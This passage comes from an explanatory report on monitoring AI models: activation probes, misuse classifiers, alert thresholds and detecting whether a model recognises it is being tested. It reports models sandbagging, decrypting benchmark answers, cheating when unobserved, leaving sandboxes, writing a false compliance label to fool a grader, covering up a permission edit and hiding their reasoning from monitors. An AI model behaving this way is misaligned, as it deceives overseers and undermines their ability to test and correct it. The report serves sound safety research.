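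Another solution, training on long prompts, worked but cost 22 times as much because the activations did not all fit in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore looked for designs that could train on short prompts and still work on long ones. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at MultiMax-like pooling on its own.

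The table gives error rates in percent on the test data. The long prompts consisted mostly of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |
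| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 2.53 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.63 |

The mean probe missed almost every attack in long prompts, and the ordinary attention probe missed most of them. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of them but flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for later experiments, avoided both failures but still missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns.

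Whether the selected probe matches a language model depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. In the table, which gives them a weight of 5, Flash has the lower error. When the researchers reduced the weight to 1 and set the thresholds again, the probe had an error of 0.88%, against 1.32% for Flash, but the probe missed about 17% of short attacks. The uncertainty is large enough that "comparable" is a fair description, and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

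The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. This usually made little difference. The choice of design mattered far more, with typical errors ranging from 2.5% for the best design to 6.4% for the linear mean probe.

### Sending the unclear cases to a language model

On its own, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean about 7,000 false alerts per million such prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested it with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

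This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, Flash handled only a small share of prompts, which the paper gives as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Adding the probe can improve on Flash alone, even though the probe is a weaker classifier, because it correctly classifies some prompts that Flash would get wrong. The error bars overlap, however, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

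Google says the research informed its deployment of probes in Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, so they may differ on live traffic. The work covers only one kind of misuse in detail.

A second stage doesn't have to be another language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, put the escalation inside the probe by adding terms for combinations of activation values:

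score = b + (one term per value) + (one term per pair of values) + (one term per group of three) + …

The first two parts are an ordinary linear probe. If they give a clear answer, the monitor stops. Otherwise, it adds the pair terms, then the larger groups. Pair terms would solve the earlier example, in which a request was medical whenever two numbers had the same sign, because the product of two such numbers is positive. On some models, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular kinds of harmful prompt. Stopping early performed as well as the full calculation and used, on average, only slightly more weights than the linear probe.

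### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that checked Claude's inputs and outputs. They were named after the written rules, or constitution, that Anthropic used to generate their training examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

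In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the replacement. They first built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, because an answer can look innocent by itself. It was more reliable than the old system but cost 50% more. To save money, they then had a smaller language model screen every exchange and pass about 10% of them to a larger one. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of this system's cost because it had to read all of them.

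A probe was therefore most useful at the first stage. In the final system, a linear probe screens every exchange, and a combination of a probe and a language-model classifier judges the ones it flags. This system used about an eighth as much compute as the version with two language models and less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier. Removing 77% of the compute would still leave about a quarter of it, so some of the saving must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from sending fewer exchanges to the second stage.

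The probe has to score the answer while Claude is still writing it, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. An exchange labelled harmful may begin with several harmless paragraphs. To deal with this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over a sliding window during training, so that one stray token couldn't mark a whole exchange as harmful. They also weighted the loss towards the tokens that mattered most, so that the probe could rate the opening as harmless until the harmful part began.

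Anthropic reports that the finished system adds roughly 1% to the computation required. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Anthropic calls this a flag rate from a shadow deployment, which normally means that the classifier scored real traffic without blocking anything. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 500 conversations in a million. If only 100 in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, most of the flags would still be false, but the system would mistakenly refuse far fewer users than the first one.

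Such monitors can be evaded, and more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing of Anthropic's system turned up one serious vulnerability.

### Sparse autoencoder features did not make better monitors

A developer might want to train a monitor on the feature strengths of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the raw activation, because people can label the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two approaches on a large collection of classification tasks, and the SAE-based probes did not beat the probes trained on raw activations.

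This makes sense because an SAE computes its features from the activation, so it can lose information but can't add any. It could still help by putting the information in a form that a classifier learns from more easily, but that advantage evidently wasn't large enough.

SAE features also take more computation than a linear probe. With a dictionary of 65,536 features, the encoder needs about 268 million multiplications to process one of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, while a linear probe needs 4,096. The encoder's share is about 3% of the model's own computation. A developer might accept this to see which labelled features contributed to an alert, but only if the labels are reliable.

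Changing the probe's design helped more. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on 12 of the same datasets, using the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. AlphaEvolve's designs raised the typical AUC by about 0.03 over an ordinary linear classifier.

### High AUC, poor alarms

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A monitor can have a high AUC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose six out of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 94 score below all of them. The AUC is 0.94. But if the developer can accept at most five false alarms in those 100 cases, the threshold has to be at least as high as the sixth-highest harmless score. Every harmful case scores below that, so the monitor detects none of them.

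Gao found a similar real case, in which monitors had to predict whether an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92 for single attempts. But with a threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

Other monitors did better. One that combined activations with the text detected 64% of high-stakes requests under a 5% limit on false alarms, compared with 38% for a monitor that used only the text. The combination also predicted 72% of refusals, compared with 61% from the text alone. These are useful gains, although a developer might have expected higher detection rates from the combined monitors' AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93. The thresholds were also cautious. On the high-stakes requests, the combined monitor's actual false-alarm rate was below 1%,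 so a looser threshold would have caught more.

Agents create another problem, because a monitor may check the same task many times. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each check, a harmless task with ten checks has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping the chance for the whole task at 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per check. Errors within one task are probably related, which would make the true figure lower than 40%, but a developer can't find it by counting errors on single checks.

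Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless examples. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. To be 95% sure that the true false-alarm rate is no more than α, the developer needs:

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

A 5% limit requires 59 tasks, and the 0.1% limit in the earlier example requires about 3,000. A chatbot's developer can easily collect that many conversations, but collecting as many independent agent tasks is harder. In Gao's test with a web-browsing agent, only 23 were available, too few even for a 10% limit, so the system set no threshold.

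Even a threshold set with enough examples can fail if conditions change. In the test with planted instructions, a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced them in 14 of 75 new cases, or 19%. If the new cases had resembled the old ones, the chance of that many false alarms would have been under 0.2%.

Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. The test with planted instructions used one fairly small model and fell two positive cases short of its planned minimum. It also counted ten attempts at each task together, and not every agent works that way. The results show that a developer should report the detection rate on new tasks at the chosen threshold, as well as AUC.

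### Numerical noise

The same model can compute slightly different activations for the same text, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. Servers process requests in batches, and changing the batch size can change that order. Number formats with fewer digits make the differences larger.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether this affects probes, using 768 of them on three open-weight models. Between two runs on the same prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts differed. None of 201,960 verdicts differed when the runs used the most precise format and only the batch size changed.

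The differences were larger once the models began generating text. A rounding difference can change the next token, and every token after it may then change too. With bfloat16, a common low-precision format, changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. The probes' verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the tokens had diverged, but in only about 0.12–0.15% where they had stayed the same, so the changes came mainly from differences in the text rather than from the probes themselves.

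Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy. If 50 verdicts change from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree. The probes in these tests classified film reviews and spam, so the exact rates may not apply to a misuse monitor with a much stricter threshold.

### How much the model's own computation adds

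A probe might detect something about how the model is handling a request, or it might only rely on the model's ability to interpret text. In the second case, another model given the same text could replace the probe, and the main reason to use activations would be that they require less compute.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They asked a model whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong, and hinted at which answer the user preferred. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

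One set of monitors used the internal states from the run that produced the answer. The others used states from the same model as it read a copy of the conversation that the researchers had altered by paraphrasing the text, putting the whole exchange into a single message, or adding a system prompt. All the monitors had to predict what happened in the original run. Each was a small set of extra weights attached to the model. It could use the model's whole record of the conversation, which made it more powerful than an ordinary probe.

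Across four models, monitors with the original states had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and those that read the exchange as a single message had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97. Monitors with the original states consistently beat the best alternative, but by at most 0.014. Even a simple measure of how strongly the model had preferred its answer to the alternative answer reached 0.92 to 0.96.

The original states helped more when paraphrasing the prompt changed how the model responded to the hint. In these cases, the AUC of the simple preference measure was as much as 0.275 lower than in the others, and a reader would find it hardest to predict the model's behaviour from the meaning of the text. In most other cases, the model's own computation added little to what a second reading could supply.

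Gao gives a theoretical reason to expect only limited gains from probes. With the weights fixed, the text completely determines the activations, so an ideal classifier could get everything a probe gets from the text alone. Real classifiers fall well short of that ideal, so activations can still help in practice. The experiment with hints covered only two-option questions answered without written reasoning, so the gain could be larger or smaller for an agent that works for hours.

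### What an alert explains

An alert shows that some activations resembled those from the harmful training examples. The score indicates a property, such as "asks for help with a cyberattack", but not its cause. The user may be planning an attack, studying for an exam or asking about a news story. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, and a reviewer can't tell from the score whether a flagged prompt is one of these.

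The score also doesn't show what the model was about to do. Google's monitor reads only the prompt, and Gemini might have refused the request anyway. The model also may not have used the property the probe detected, as with the postcode flag that had a weight of 0. Although Anthropic compares the information its probes read to Claude's "gut intuitions" about a request, the labels used to train the probes recorded whether an exchange was harmful, not how Claude judged it. Any pattern that tends to occur with dangerous subjects could therefore produce a high score.

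Some designs give a reviewer more information. A probe that pools over short windows can identify the ten tokens that set off the alarm, which is very helpful when the prompt has 900,000 tokens. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe can show which combinations of neurons raised the score. Both explain how the monitor reached its score, but not why the model produced those activations.

To find that out, a developer has to investigate the alert in the ways described earlier, starting by reproducing the failure. Khatri's results suggest saving the exact text the model wrote as well as the user's prompt. If the developer saves only the prompt and runs the model again, rounding differences may lead to a different answer that doesn't trigger the alert.

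## Checking for beliefs a model does not state

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test results can be badly wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests.

- misbehaviour in testing: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%
- misbehaviour in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

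To correct the 2.8%, the developer needs to know how often the model recognises a test and how much this changes its behaviour. The developer may not be able to learn either from the model's answers, because a model that is always careful and one that is careful only when tested can give the same answers in tests.

Recognising a test can also distort measurements of a model's ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web research test and decrypted the answers, which inflates its score. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible, for example as a way for a model to reduce the monitoring it faces.

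Some outside evidence suggests that a recent model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other test environments, but it did on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

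### What written reasoning still reveals

The easiest way to find out whether a model has recognised a test is to read its chain of thought. In 2025, models sometimes wrote very openly there. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a model that wrote out all ten correct answers to a test, then submitted only five and deliberately made two of them wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag (deliberately underperform) undetected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's model card calls the loss of monitorability "substantial".

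Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing. The tests show that Astra can hide its reasoning, but not how often it does so without being told to. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages in the text, and it rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. But it still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

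Checking for unstated beliefs could become more urgent as model designs change. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs an activation through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque.

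Anthropic has reported a milder trend, describing the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 was among Anthropic's most capable models at controlling this text, which the company called weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, had stronger covert capabilities, but not strong enough to overturn the company's case that the model was safe to release.

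Mythos 5.2 states more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspects it is being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, for example, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate could come from better training, more frequent recognition of tests, or both.

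### Looking for awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model is told that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its reasoning never mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on this transcript, and one explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

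To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers used the following procedure:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out its tool calls.
2. Have the NLA explain the activation at each token.
3. Have a language model grade each explanation for signs that the model thinks it is being tested.
4. Count the transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 explanations shows such a sign.

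Two of the researchers labelled 186 explanations by hand, and the grader's labels matched 97% of theirs. The hardest part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe the task's format. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as showing awareness of a test, because GPQA is a benchmark, while a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format did not. The agreement shows that the grader classified the explanations much as the researchers did, but not that the explanations were true.

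The study covered 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of ability. By this measure, the model's awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of them. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Written awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

To get a rough noise level for comparison, the researchers ran the procedure on 50 transcripts of ordinary Claude Code use inside Anthropic. It flagged two, or 4%. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a test where only slightly more than 5% of transcripts were flagged isn't clearly different from ordinary work. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, and the NLA had evidently picked up that subject rather than a suspicion that the conversation itself was a test.

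### Three checks on the measure

The researchers had no record of what Opus 4.6 believed, so they varied conditions that should affect its beliefs and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

**Evaluation against deployment.** Evaluation awareness was low in the Claude Code transcripts and in ordinary user traffic. The researchers also included traffic flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, because it can resemble an alignment test. Comparing evaluations with deployment can't rule out that the NLA was responding to the style of the text, since benchmark questions rarely look like users' requests.

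To steer the model, the researchers subtracted its activations on a neutral prompt from those on a matching prompt that said the model was being tested. Adding this direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered awareness. This happened even on multiple-choice tests where the model never wrote about being tested, so the NLA was responding to more than the questions' format. But the researchers changed the activations at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the added direction might have led the NLA to mention testing even if the model made no use of it.

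Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, one chemistry question became a message from someone who had made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four it was, with the same measurements and possible answers. Measured awareness of being tested was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences could be noise. Because the task hardly changed, its subject matter can't explain the drop. But the rewriting also removed test-like wording, so the check can't fully separate a reaction to that wording from a belief that the prompt is a test.

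Together, the checks make it likely that the measure tracks something related to the model recognizing that it is being tested. They do not show that this recognition affected the model's answers.

### Why 20% awareness is not a 20% belief

The score depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation has a 0.1% chance of being graded as aware, and the chances are independent, the share of transcripts that count as aware is:

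- with 50 tokens: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%
- with 200 tokens: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the choice of one explanation in 50 is arbitrary, and that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. For example, if the score falls from 20% to 5% when prompts are made more realistic, the changes probably made the test harder to recognise, but the scores don't show how confident the model was before or after.

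On the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model's written responses did. One reason is that a response could run to thousands of tokens, with only a few expressing suspicion of a test. If 60 tokens out of 3,000 did so, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The NLA's explanations also didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where it was written. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test, and a developer should also search the text.

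### A false label for a grader

A model may also take its grader into account. In a training transcript from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro, which the task prohibited, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader. According to The Decoder, the NLA described the line as a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

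The Decoder calls this a deliberate attempt to deceive the grader, which is a natural reading. But anyone who read the script could see that the label was false and might well guess why it was there. The NLA's verbalizer is a language model and could have made the same guess. An intervention would provide stronger evidence. For example, researchers could suppress the activity related to a grader and check whether the false label disappears. The closest test the researchers report used a different model, Opus 4.6, which gave even numbers less often after they changed "reward" to "penalty" in an NLA explanation.

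In another Mythos Preview case, two kinds of internal evidence agreed. The model inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that representations associated with "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and that the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic says such cover-ups were extremely rare, and they seem to have occurred only in earlier versions. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated goal.

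### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Developers can estimate the effect of test recognition by running an evaluation normally, then again while subtracting the "being tested" direction from the model's activations. In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic did this on nine alignment tests at increasing strengths. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested even without the subtraction. On the other three, both written and NLA-measured awareness fell steadily as the subtraction grew stronger.

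Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to misbehave, as described earlier. The blogger akulakov reports that Mythos Preview cooperated with misuse and deceived people more often when Anthropic suppressed these representations, and describes the increases as consistent but not dramatic.

These results fit the suspicion that the models behave well partly because they think they are being watched. But *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy* quotes Anthropic's less troubling explanation that noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The difference matters more for judging the model's motives than for predicting harm. A real task may not remind the model of its principles, so the model could behave worse there under either explanation.

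The subtraction could also make a model behave worse by disrupting something unrelated to tests. Subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude would help check for this. A model that can't consider being tested also differs slightly from a model in ordinary use, which may sometimes mistake a real task for a test.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used another measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from its automated audit and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even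 in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge who connects awareness to a choice hasn't shown what the model would have chosen without it. The 43% also leaves out transcripts where the model recognised the test but the judge saw no effect on its actions.

### Whether to call it a belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, although they accept that its true beliefs can't be observed. But an activation can carry information about tests without the model believing that it is in one, as in the two Claude Code conversations about designing evaluations. The same problem arises with emotions. Transformer reports that when Mythos Preview lacked a tool to delete some files and emptied them instead, a representation labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. That label doesn't establish that the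 model felt guilty.

To be reasonably called a "belief", the representation should at least respond to evidence about whether the situation is a test, and should affect what the model does. The realistic prompts provide some evidence of the first, and the suppression experiments provide some evidence of the second. But the suppression experiments concern a general direction for being tested, not the detailed sentences an NLA writes, so they don't show that Opus 4.6 had the specific thought that someone had constructed the blackmail scenario to manipulate it. It is safer to say that a model represents its situation as a test and that this can change its behaviour, and a developer doesn't need to claim more than this to correct a test result.

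### Asking the model

Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation takes much less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that its answers might also track whether it was aware of being evaluated, but give two reasons to prefer an NLA. The model can look back over the whole conversation when it answers and connect clues it hadn't connected at the time, and it might also lie.

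The first reason is sound, because a question asked later measures what the model can work out at that point. An NLA has less information because it sees only one activation at a time, though its verbalizer's output can still be a guess. The researchers also suggest that an NLA's explanation may be accurate even when the target model would answer dishonestly, because training rewards the NLA for capturing the whole activation. This is less reassuring given the earlier evidence that false explanations can reconstruct an activation almost as well as true ones.

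Developers could apply the same three checks to the follow-up question as to the NLA, with little extra work. But if a developer suspects that a model is deliberately hiding something, the model's answers deserve less weight. The developer could then check them against a probe trained on transcripts known to be either tests or real use, since the probe doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on a verbalizer's wording.
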